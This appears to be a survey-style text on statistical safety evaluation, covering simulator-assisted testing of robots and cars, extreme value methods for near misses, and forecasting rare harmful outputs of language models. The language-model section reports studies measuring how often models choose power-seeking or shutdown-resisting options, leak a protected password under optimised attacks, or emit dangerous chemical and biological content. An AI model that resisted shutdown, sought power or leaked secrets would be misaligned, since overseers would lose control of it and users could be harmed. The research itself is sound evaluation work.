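In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. For their method, SureSim, they used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They repeatedly drew 60 paired trials from these tests and added hundreds of simulations with other objects.

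| Control software | Starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | Five | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose | Four | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose | Three | −0.05 | None |

The only difference between the last two rows is that one excludes a starting position that was harder than the others both in reality and in the simulator. Among the remaining trials, however, the simulator could not predict which would go badly. A simulator may therefore become less useful as developers remove a system's obvious weaknesses, because the failures that remain are harder to predict.

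Simulation also replaces fewer real trials than the control-variate formula suggests. At a correlation of 0.72 and with 700 extra simulations, 60 real trials should give as precise an estimate as about 115 real trials alone, but with SureSim they were equivalent to about 80. Part of the difference comes from using confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size. Badithela and colleagues warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* lack this guarantee because they rely on an estimated variance, which can be too low. In a check that used one simulator in place of reality, these intervals contained the true value less often as the researchers added simulations.

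### Learning from unpaired data

Old test records rarely pair a real test with a simulated one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to train a network that predicts the outcome of a real test from a description of the scene. The estimator then uses the network's predictions in place of simulated outcomes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a driving system on American roads and measured how far its planned paths in Germany deviated from the recorded ones. The network learned from the American results and some German ones, then made predictions for 86,848 further German scenes. Adding these predictions reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%, so 100 German tests gave the same precision as about 118 to 125 would have given without them.

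A second experiment used detailed simulations in place of real driving. Records from five earlier versions of the software reduced the variance of the estimate for the current version by 38.4%, so 200 tests gave about the same precision as 325 would have without those records.

After a change of place or software, conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state φ, the probability that the new setting is no worse than the old one. This method does not, because it uses the old results only to train the predictor, not as evidence of reliability. If the old results are irrelevant, the predictions are poor and the interval is wider, but the German tests still correct the average error.

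Developers have also begun to replace physics simulators with models that generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that these models also need to be checked against real outcomes paired with the predicted ones. It cites one study that used more than 1,600 real evaluations to check how such a model ranked robot software.

### Choosing and matching the cases

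The proof that the estimator is unbiased requires both the paired and the simulated-only cases to come from the operational profile. Suppose a simulator is accurate except on wet nights, when it understates the failure rate by one percentage point. If wet nights make up 10% of use, the right correction is 0.1 points. Testers who do half their real driving on wet nights would add 0.5 points, and testers who never drive on wet nights would add nothing. Luo and colleagues note that real data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations. Testers can reweight such data, as in importance sampling, if they know how they selected the cases.

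SureSim met this condition only approximately. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the researchers took their extra simulated objects from a separate library and removed those unlike the real ones. If the simulated robot failed 5 percentage points less often on the remaining library objects than on the real objects' models, the prediction-powered estimate above would be 5 points too low. Running more simulations or randomly sampling more objects from the same library would not reveal the error.

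Imperfect pairing mainly reduces precision. A robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same starting position, and a single simulation cannot predict which will happen. Suppose that half the variance in real outcomes comes from differences between cases and half from chance. Even if a simulator gets every case's success rate right, one simulated run per case gives a correlation of 0.5 with real outcomes, so 100 real tests combined with the simulator are as precise as 133 real tests alone. Averaging many simulated runs of each case raises the correlation to 0.71 and the equivalent number of real tests to 200. Badithela and colleagues did this by simulating 20 slightly different versions of each starting position.

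Pairing can introduce bias if engineers treat the paired cases specially, for example by adjusting friction and lighting separately for each one until its simulation matches the real result. The measured error would then fall to zero, but the simulations without a matching real test would be as wrong as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require the prediction rule to be independent of the data used to correct it. Engineers can still improve the simulator, but they need fresh real tests afterwards.

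A small set of pairs also gives only a rough idea of how good the simulator is. With 60 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.59, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.40 and 0.73, so the best achievable variance could be anywhere from 84% of the original down to 46%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell which of two simulators has the higher correlation.

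### Grading language models

Human grading is the expensive step in testing language models. A second model, called a judge, can grade thousands of answers while people grade a few hundred of them. The average difference between the human and judge grades on the answers both graded is then used to correct the judge's overall score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the scaled form of the estimator to make this correction and compares automatic metrics by how much human work they save.

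The number of human grades saved depends on how often the model under test is wrong. Suppose that a judge correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, and that it can grade unlimited answers. If the model answers 10% of questions wrongly, 100 human grades combined with the judge's grades give an estimate as precise as 164 human grades alone. The equivalent figure falls to 107 if the model answers 1% wrongly, and to 101 at 0.1%. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but at the 0.1% error rate it rejects about 101 of every 1,000 answers, and only one of those is wrong.

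### When no real test fails

For rare failures, the squared correlation ρ² between simulated and real outcomes is roughly the fraction of real failures that the simulator predicts, multiplied by the fraction of simulated failures that would also happen in reality. If both fractions are 80%, for example, the correlation is about 0.8. Even with a simulator this good, measuring a failure probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value would take 36 million real tests, compared with 100 million without the simulator.

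Testers with a realistic budget could not establish that the simulator was this good either. Suppose a car fails once in a million real runs, but its simulator predicts one failure in 10 million. In 1,000 paired tests, there is a 99.9% chance that no real test fails, and the paired simulations will almost certainly pass too. If there are no failures, every difference between the real and simulated results is zero, so the correction and the estimated variance of the differences are also zero. The usual confidence interval then reflects only the number of simulations. After 10 billion simulations, the testers would report one failure in 10 million runs, plus or minus 6%, when the true rate is ten times as high.

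As with importance sampling, the estimator is unbiased only because rare overestimates offset its usual underestimates. About once in 1,000 repetitions, a real failure would raise the estimate to roughly one in 1,000. Intervals can also be unreliable for simple counts of rare events. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) finds that two common intervals, the normal and the Wilson, can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. The exact interval meets its stated level but is wider than necessary.

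The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability that a case fails in reality but passes in the simulator. If 1,000 cases tested both ways show no such mismatch, the probability of a mismatch is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million cases with no mismatch, which is as many real tests as the car would need without the simulator.

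*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses imaginary bets to estimate the average real outcome. For each candidate value of that average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against it. If the candidate is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The testers reject every candidate for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining candidates form a 95% confidence interval. The testers use the simulator only to set the stakes, so a poor simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid, provided that the real outcomes are independent, come from one unchanging distribution and lie within known limits. Under the same conditions, the testers can stop at any time and the interval remains valid.

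However, the gambler can't stake more than he has. If he bets that failures are rarer than a candidate value p, the largest permitted stake multiplies his money by 1/(1 − p) after each success. Reaching 20 units without a failure requires (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, which is the formula for failure-free testing. Rejecting a failure probability of one in a thousand takes 2,995 successes, even with perfect advice.

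### Bounding the simulation gap

Simulated and real runs differ slightly in almost every test, so engineers can measure this gap without waiting for a failure. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) draws N random combinations of a system's state and control input, compares the real response with the simulated one for each, and records the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new combination from the same distribution produces a larger difference is at most ε. Engineers can then look for a controller that tolerates an error of that size.

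Suppose that the simulated and real cars' stopping positions differ by at most 40 centimetres in 2,995 comparisons. At 95% confidence, larger differences occur in at most one case in 1,000. If the simulated car stops at least 50 centimetres short of an obstacle in all but one case in a million, the real car hits it in at most about one case in 1,000. Nearly all of this bound comes from the limit on how often larger differences occur, and lowering that limit to one in a million would again take 3 million comparisons. The comparisons must also cover the states that the car will reach in use. A new controller may take the car into states that the engineers rarely or never sampled.

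Engineers can get a stronger result from the same tests only by assuming something about the cases they did not compare. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) assumes a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the gap can change from one state to the next. If every speed is within one kilometre per hour of a tested speed, and the gap changes by at most 3 centimetres for each kilometre per hour, then a largest measured gap of 40 centimetres implies a gap of at most 43 centimetres at every speed, which is within the 50-centimetre margin. But the limit has to hold everywhere, and a patch of ice could violate it by changing the stopping position by metres.

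*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar assumption to the environment as a whole. It describes each environment by a set of numbers, which might represent friction or weight, and estimates those numbers from real data. The expected safety cost in the real world is at most the limit that the system met in training, plus a constant multiplied by the expected error in the estimated numbers, which shrinks with more real data. The result assumes that the safety cost changes smoothly with the numbers, that the system met its safety limit in every training environment, and that the numbers can describe the real environment. If the simulator has a setting for friction but none for fog, fitting it to real data collected in fog can only produce a wrong estimate of friction.

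## Extrapolating from mild events to severe ones

A fleet that drives a million miles without a crash will still have braked late or passed too close to something many times. The formula for failure-free evidence gives these near misses no weight, since a mile with one counts the same as a mile on an empty road. With extreme value theory, analysts can use near misses by fitting a curve to the most extreme ones on record and extending it to the level at which a failure would occur. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records.

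### Threshold, scale and shape

In the peaks-over-threshold method, analysts choose a high threshold and keep only the measurements beyond it. The amount by which a measurement passes the threshold is its excess, y. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow

P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Events above the threshold count as extreme. The scale, σ, sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape, ξ, determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each further step of σ divides the probability by about 2.7. The probability falls more slowly if ξ is positive, and no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ| if ξ is negative.

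Suppose analysts count an encounter between two cars as a near miss when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, and the scale σ is 0.5 seconds. A crash has a time to collision of zero, which is an excess of 2 seconds, or 4σ. The table shows what the formula predicts for a junction with 100 near misses a year.

| Shape ξ | Probability that a near miss becomes a crash | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|---|
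| 0.2 | 0.053 | 5.3 a year |
| 0 | 0.018 | 1.8 a year |
| −0.2 | 0.0003 | One in 31 years |

At a shape of −0.25, the largest possible excess is exactly 2 seconds, and the predicted probability of a crash is zero.

A few hundred observations may not be enough to tell these shapes apart, because most observations fall below the threshold. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) cites an earlier study that treated the top 12% of conflicts as extreme. At that rate, 500 recorded encounters would give 60 excesses. When the true shape is near zero, the standard error of its estimate from n independent excesses is about 1/√n, which is 0.13 for 60 excesses. A true shape of zero could easily give an estimate anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25, which covers every row of the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 400 excesses, which would require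 more than 3,000 encounters.

Lowering the threshold provides more data, but it also lets ordinary driving influence the fit of a formula that is an approximation for extreme events. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls the choice of threshold a bottleneck in this kind of safety analysis. Analysts can check a threshold by raising it, because ξ stays the same above every higher threshold if the formula is correct. The estimate of ξ will still vary somewhat, since each increase discards data.

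Successive excesses may also be related. When a queue of cars brakes sharply, several near misses can have one cause, and they provide less information than the same number of unrelated events. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a study of traffic signals that give pedestrians a head start, found this dependence and added a Markov chain to account for it. Dividing the data into blocks, such as hours, and keeping only the worst event in each also reduces the dependence, but it discards every other extreme event in the block.

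### From near misses to crashes

Long before traffic engineers used extreme value theory, they estimated crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists the advantages of fitting a curve instead. Analysts no longer need to assume a fixed ratio, they can estimate the risk without crash records, and the measure of closeness defines precisely what a near miss is. Analysts can also choose a measure that suits the type of crash. For example, in 2006 Songchitruksa and Tarko studied right-angle crashes at urban junctions using post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

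The evidence that such predictions match recorded crashes is mostly comparative. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), which fits the curve to near misses from a traffic simulator, cites two earlier studies to support its claim that extreme value models predict crash frequency more accurately than regression models. A method can be more accurate than regression and still be wrong by a large factor, and crash records are often too short to reveal this. Five recorded crashes in a year are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. In the junction example, they would be strong evidence against a shape of −0.2 but would not distinguish between 0 and 0.2. Crash records are an even weaker check on predictions of fatal crashes, where extrapolation is needed most.

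Recent studies have used sensors on automated cars to record near misses. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) took its data from Waymo cars and kept only the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles, because the same pair appears in many successive frames. It also let the estimated risk depend on how the vehicles were moving, and found that sharper steering went with a higher risk of a near miss. A review, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), describes similar work on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a later extension that added near misses with roadside structures. These studies estimate the crash risk on a stretch of road, not how often the driving software itself will crash.

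*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers the method for that second purpose, as a replacement for the usual failure-free test of an automated driving system. Extrapolation requires danger to vary smoothly, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* points out, but safety software can introduce an abrupt change. Suppose a car brakes as hard as it can whenever the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Events between 2 and 1.5 seconds show how often the car gets into trouble, but not how often the emergency braking fails. A curve fitted to them would overstate the crash risk if the braking nearly always works. If the analysts also include the events in which the braking worked, all of which ended with time to spare, the fitted shape parameter may be negative enough to make a crash look impossible.

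### When crashes have different causes

Near misses are a poor guide to crashes that happen in a different way. Suppose a car has 1,000 near misses in a million miles, all because it braked late for something it had seen, and the fitted curve predicts one crash in 10 million miles. The car also has a detection fault that makes it hit a pedestrian without braking once in a million miles on average. Its true crash rate is then eleven times the predicted rate. The chance that the fault causes no crash in those million miles is 37%, and in that case nobody could tell from the fit that the prediction is wrong.

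One reply is that hidden faults cause near misses too, because other people often get out of the way. If pedestrians escape in nine out of ten such encounters, a million miles should contain about nine near misses in which the car never braked. Engineers who investigated each near miss would very probably find the fault. But they would need an independent record of the road, because the car's own log would omit any pedestrian the car failed to detect.

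Another response is to fit a separate curve for each type of crash, as Songchitruksa and Tarko did for right-angle crashes, or to let the curve depend on conditions such as speed. Both approaches separate unlike events if analysts know which differences matter, but they leave less data for fitting each curve.

The method is most defensible when analysts extrapolate only to crashes that develop through near misses and set a separate bound on the rate of crashes that come without warning. That bound needs its own evidence, such as failure-free driving, and near-miss data do not reduce the amount required.

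### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before the public sends it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used extreme value theory to predict failures that appear only at the larger scale. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, a query it has refused a hundred times may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It serves the same purpose as time to collision because it shows how close a query came to causing a failure.

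The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line and extends it to rarer queries. A straight line on this plot corresponds to the extreme value formula with ξ equal to zero, so the method assumes the shape and estimates only the position and scale.

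Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries increases tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. Even if the tail is straight, the slope is uncertain by at least 30% with only ten points. That alone would put the forecast for 100,000 queries between about 0.5% and 4%.

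In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested Anthropic models from 2024 on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast the results for much larger numbers. For most forecasts, they defined failure as producing one particular harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. They compared the straight line with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the two methods' average logarithmic errors, converted into factors.

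| Quantity forecast | Straight line wrong by | Log-normal wrong by |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, for one key word | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The straight-line method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release an unsafe model.

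The errors were much smaller in two other tests, partly because the probabilities were higher. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for key information. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the other, they varied the instructions a company might give a model and measured how often it chose options such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The typical error was 15%, rising to a factor of about 1.5 where no test instruction had made the bad option the more likely choice. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

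None of the extrapolations covered more than about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, so even a slight bend in the line could matter. They also assume that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution, but people who want harmful answers will change their queries when the first ones fail. They leave such changes to later work.

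### Where the forecasts failed

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though it extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050.

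Jones and colleagues trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when analysts fit the line to ten points. The second is that the tail is curved for many common distributions, including the normal. The third is a rare kind of query missing from the test set, which makes the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues generated their main queries from a single instruction, whereas WildChat's came from many users with different purposes. That difference may explain why forecasts were more often too high for the generated queries and more often too low for WildChat.

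A test set can miss a rare kind of query even if it is drawn from the deployment distribution. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no attacks, a line fitted to it describes only ordinary prompts, just as a curve fitted to late braking describes only the hazards the car has encountered.

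Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, measure the forecast error, and train the model to reduce it. In the password experiment, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, it fell by a factor of about three.

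A more predictable model is not necessarily safer. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Training on a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways that the score does not measure, such as leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none. The method also needs a large set of prompts that resemble those in deployment, so it is most useful to a developer who must make many forecasts of the same kind.

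### Measuring the risk of each query

The forecasts also depend on how well analysts can measure the elicitation probabilities. The probability of one fixed sentence is easy to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer, using a second language model as the judge. They make harmful answers more common by altering the tested model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a query. They then correct for this change with importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

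Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single test misses. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% had produced at least one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and found that the rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

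They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were reliable. This was an easy test because a random split puts at least one paraphrase of almost every request in the first group, so the second group contains new wordings but hardly any new subjects. The second group is also only about 2.3 times as large as the first. The result therefore does not show that the predictions would hold for a kind of request that nobody had tested.

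### Extrapolating from internal activations

All these methods measure how close particular queries come to failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations could be used to estimate the probability of an output that no tested input had produced. They used small networks of one, two and four layers, with inputs made of randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the network's top choice for the next one. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities on 4.3 billion random inputs, selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the network.

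Their main method splits the final activations for each input into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target. Suppose the target requires unusual values in both parts, and each part is unusual in 10 of 10,000 inputs, but never both in the same input. Plain sampling finds no failures. Recombining the parts gives 100 million combinations, of which 10 × 10 = 100 produce the target, so the estimated probability is one in a million.

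Engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for redundant channels, and both calculations assume independence. The true probability is one in 1,000 if the two parts are always unusual together, and zero if they never are. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other at extreme values.

Wu and Hilton found that two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the target, were more accurate than recombining activations. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the top score, was barely better than guessing the same value every time. They still favour further work on activations because a search can fail completely. For example, if a network calculated a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be impossible to reverse, nobody could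 find an input that produced a given output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

The ranking depended partly on how they scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their score could not handle, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment. Under that score, importance sampling did worse than recombining activations, because it often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned zero. Recombination avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

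Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the activations, moving in stages towards values that produce the target. It was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. Their method uses a fitted distribution of activations instead of recombining separate inputs, and some of its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tail. It can also reach activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certified bound.

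Both comparisons used networks far smaller than commercial models and counted a single token as the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event estimation to complete answers, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of stories from a model trained on simple tales. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, which let them calculate the exact probability of every input but produced strings unlike anything a user would write. They suggest using a separate generative model to supply more realistic inputs, but these would still have to match the queries people actually send.

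## Assumptions shared by all these arguments

The formula for failure-free evidence, (1 − p)^n, is valid only if the tests are independent, and almost every method built on it makes the same assumption. The methods also assume that the record describes failures in enough detail and that a system behaves in tests as it does in use.

### Tests that are not independent

Software failures tend to come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons. Successive inputs resemble one another, so a car that fails in fog will probably keep failing until it leaves the fog. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and cause more. Successes cluster too, which matters more to a tester who has seen no failures, because a thousand miles without failure on one quiet road are much weaker evidence of reliability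 than the same distance on different roads.

Salako and Zhao use a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two numbers: x, the failure probability, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The trials are independent if λ equals x, and positively correlated if λ is larger. Because the overall failure probability has to stay at x, the chance of a failure after a success is (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The system therefore passes n tests with probability

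(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

When the failure probability x is small, each test after the first is worth about 1 − λ independent tests. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and showing that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses takes about 29,900 failure-free tests, instead of the 2,995 needed if tests were independent. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are, so tests after the first add no evidence.

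A tester who knew λ could simply run more tests, but a record without failures gives no direct measurement of it. Salako and Zhao instead ask for δ, the assessor's prior probability that the outcomes are positively correlated, and apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The worst prior puts the whole of δ on a system just worse than the claimed bound p, with λ equal to 1. For small failure probabilities, the worst-case confidence after n failure-free tests is approximately

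C ≈ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − δ)e^(−pn) + δ],

where ε is the engineering goal and θ the prior confidence that the developers have met it. In one of their examples, the goal is one failure in 100,000 demands, θ is 0.75 and the claim is one failure in 10,000. The table applies the formula to these values, with and without a 1% doubt about independence.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence with no doubt | Confidence with δ = 1% |
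|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.99% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.99% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.3% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises to about 97.5% as failure-free tests accumulate, then collapses. A system that exactly meets its goal has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 tests without a failure, so a test that cannot reveal failures explains such a record better. For example, the cases might all be easy, or the oracle that checks the answers might miss wrong ones.

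The effect also occurs with a complete prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, fully specify the prior for the failure probability and leave only the correlation open. They prove that the worst-case confidence still eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives positive correlation any nonzero probability. Doubts about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, have no noticeable effect on confidence when the record is failure-free.

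Very small doubts about independence can matter. After 100,000 failure-free tests, Salako and Zhao obtain a 99% confidence bound of 4.7 × 10^−5 if the tests are certain to be independent. A doubt of only 0.35% raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high. The increase follows from the formula, in which a θ of 0.7 reproduces their bound for independent tests. With that value, the weight on good systems shrinks to 0.7e^(−1), or 26%, after 100,000 tests, so any doubt larger than about a hundredth of that, 0.26%, rules out 99% confidence in any low bound.

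This result is pessimistic because it allows λ to be exactly 1. An assessor who can set an upper limit below 1 avoids much of the problem. If failures follow failures at most half the time, the doubtful system passes n tests with a probability of about e^(−pn/2). In the table's example, this shrinks much faster than the good system's e^(−εn), so confidence again rises towards certainty. With a limit of 0.9, the two probabilities shrink at the same rate, and confidence levels off at 98.7%. Evidence about how long runs of failures last, perhaps from earlier versions that failed often, can therefore be more useful than further testing.

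Confidence also stays higher if the system might have no faults, because a fault-free system can pass any number of tests. No one could assume this of a pedestrian detector, but Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is free of faults. With a 1% doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises steadily but never exceeds 98.6%, or 0.7/0.71.

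A few failures can help testers gain confidence in a system, because a failure among many successes proves that λ is not 1. If λ were 1, the system would have failed every time or never. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty as further successes accumulate, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. But if the failures are isolated and δ is at least as large as θ, the confidence is zero however long testing continues. Testers can rule out one cause of false success without waiting for a failure by planting wrong answers and checking that the oracle catches them.

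The independence assumption matters little over a short record, as the table's second row shows. A bigger problem may be that the Klotz model links each outcome only to the one before, so it cannot represent a fault that appears every winter or one that a software update introduces.

### What the failure record leaves out

A log may show that a system failed without showing how. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can raise a false alarm, with probability a, or miss a danger, with probability m. If a log separates the two, a record of n decisions with j false alarms and k missed dangers has a probability proportional to

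a^j × m^k × (1 − a − m)^(n − j − k).

If the log gives only the total number of failures, the first two factors become (a + m)^(j + k).

Both logs lead to the same confidence until the first failure, after which the results can be completely different. Suppose that the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its goal, and certain that its total failure probability, a + m, is at least one in 10^15. The monitor then raises one false alarm. Because the floor applies only to the total, the sceptic may suppose that every good monitor fails only by missing dangers. Under that assumption, a good monitor could not have raised the false alarm, so the worst-case confidence drops permanently to zero, as it would for a car with a floor of zero.

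An assessor with the coarser log cannot see this, because they know only that something failed and have to compare the record with a total failure probability, which is never zero. With the goal, floor and claim from the earlier driverless-car example, a failure after 69 million correct decisions would seem to require another 1.49 billion to restore 95% confidence. That figure comes from a method designed to be conservative, yet an assessor with the same prior and a more detailed log could not justify it.

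Salako and Muhammad show how to use a coarse log safely. For any one prior, the confidence from the coarse log is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible combination of failure types, so it can be higher than the lowest of them. The assessor should therefore calculate the confidence for every combination and report the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

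Under the weak prior, the lowest result is still zero. Setting a separate floor for each type of failure fixes this. If each floor is one in 10^15, the formula requires about 1.50 billion further decisions in the same example, hardly more than with the coarse log. The difference is much larger when the failure-free record was very long and supported a claim close to the goal. Salako and Muhammad find that after about 900 billion correct decisions, recovery from one failure takes some 10 trillion more, about a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. The good monitor in the worst prior now almost never raises false alarms but misses dangers nearly as often as its goal allows, so a long run of successes counts against it as well.

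A single false alarm does not show that the monitor is dangerous, and the zero depends heavily on how analysts define the types of failure. Almost any failure is the first of its type if they describe it finely enough, for example as a false alarm beside a tram in the rain. Without a floor for each type, every new type would add another way for confidence to collapse. Assessors therefore need to define the types and justify the floors before testing, because a floor added after a failure could be chosen just to preserve the claim.

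Identifying the type of failure is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often by simulation, and an error in the simulation can lead them to label a justified intervention as a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in these labels.

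They use the same reasoning to explain why Popov found that CBI could be too optimistic when it pooled different driving conditions. CBI gives the most pessimistic answer for a particular record and statistical model, but a record that distinguished wet nights from dry days might lead to a more pessimistic one.

### Conservative for one measure, optimistic for another

The worst prior also depends on the question. A regulator may want to know the probability that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, while an insurer may want the expected number of deaths per mile. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn that the most pessimistic prior for one question can be optimistic for the other.

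Both worst priors put a weight of θ at the engineering goal. For the regulator's question, the remaining weight goes just above the claimed bound p, as before. For the insurer's question, it goes to the failure probability q that maximizes the expected number of deaths. This q is an intermediate value, as in confidence bootstrapping, and is close to 1/n after n failure-free miles.

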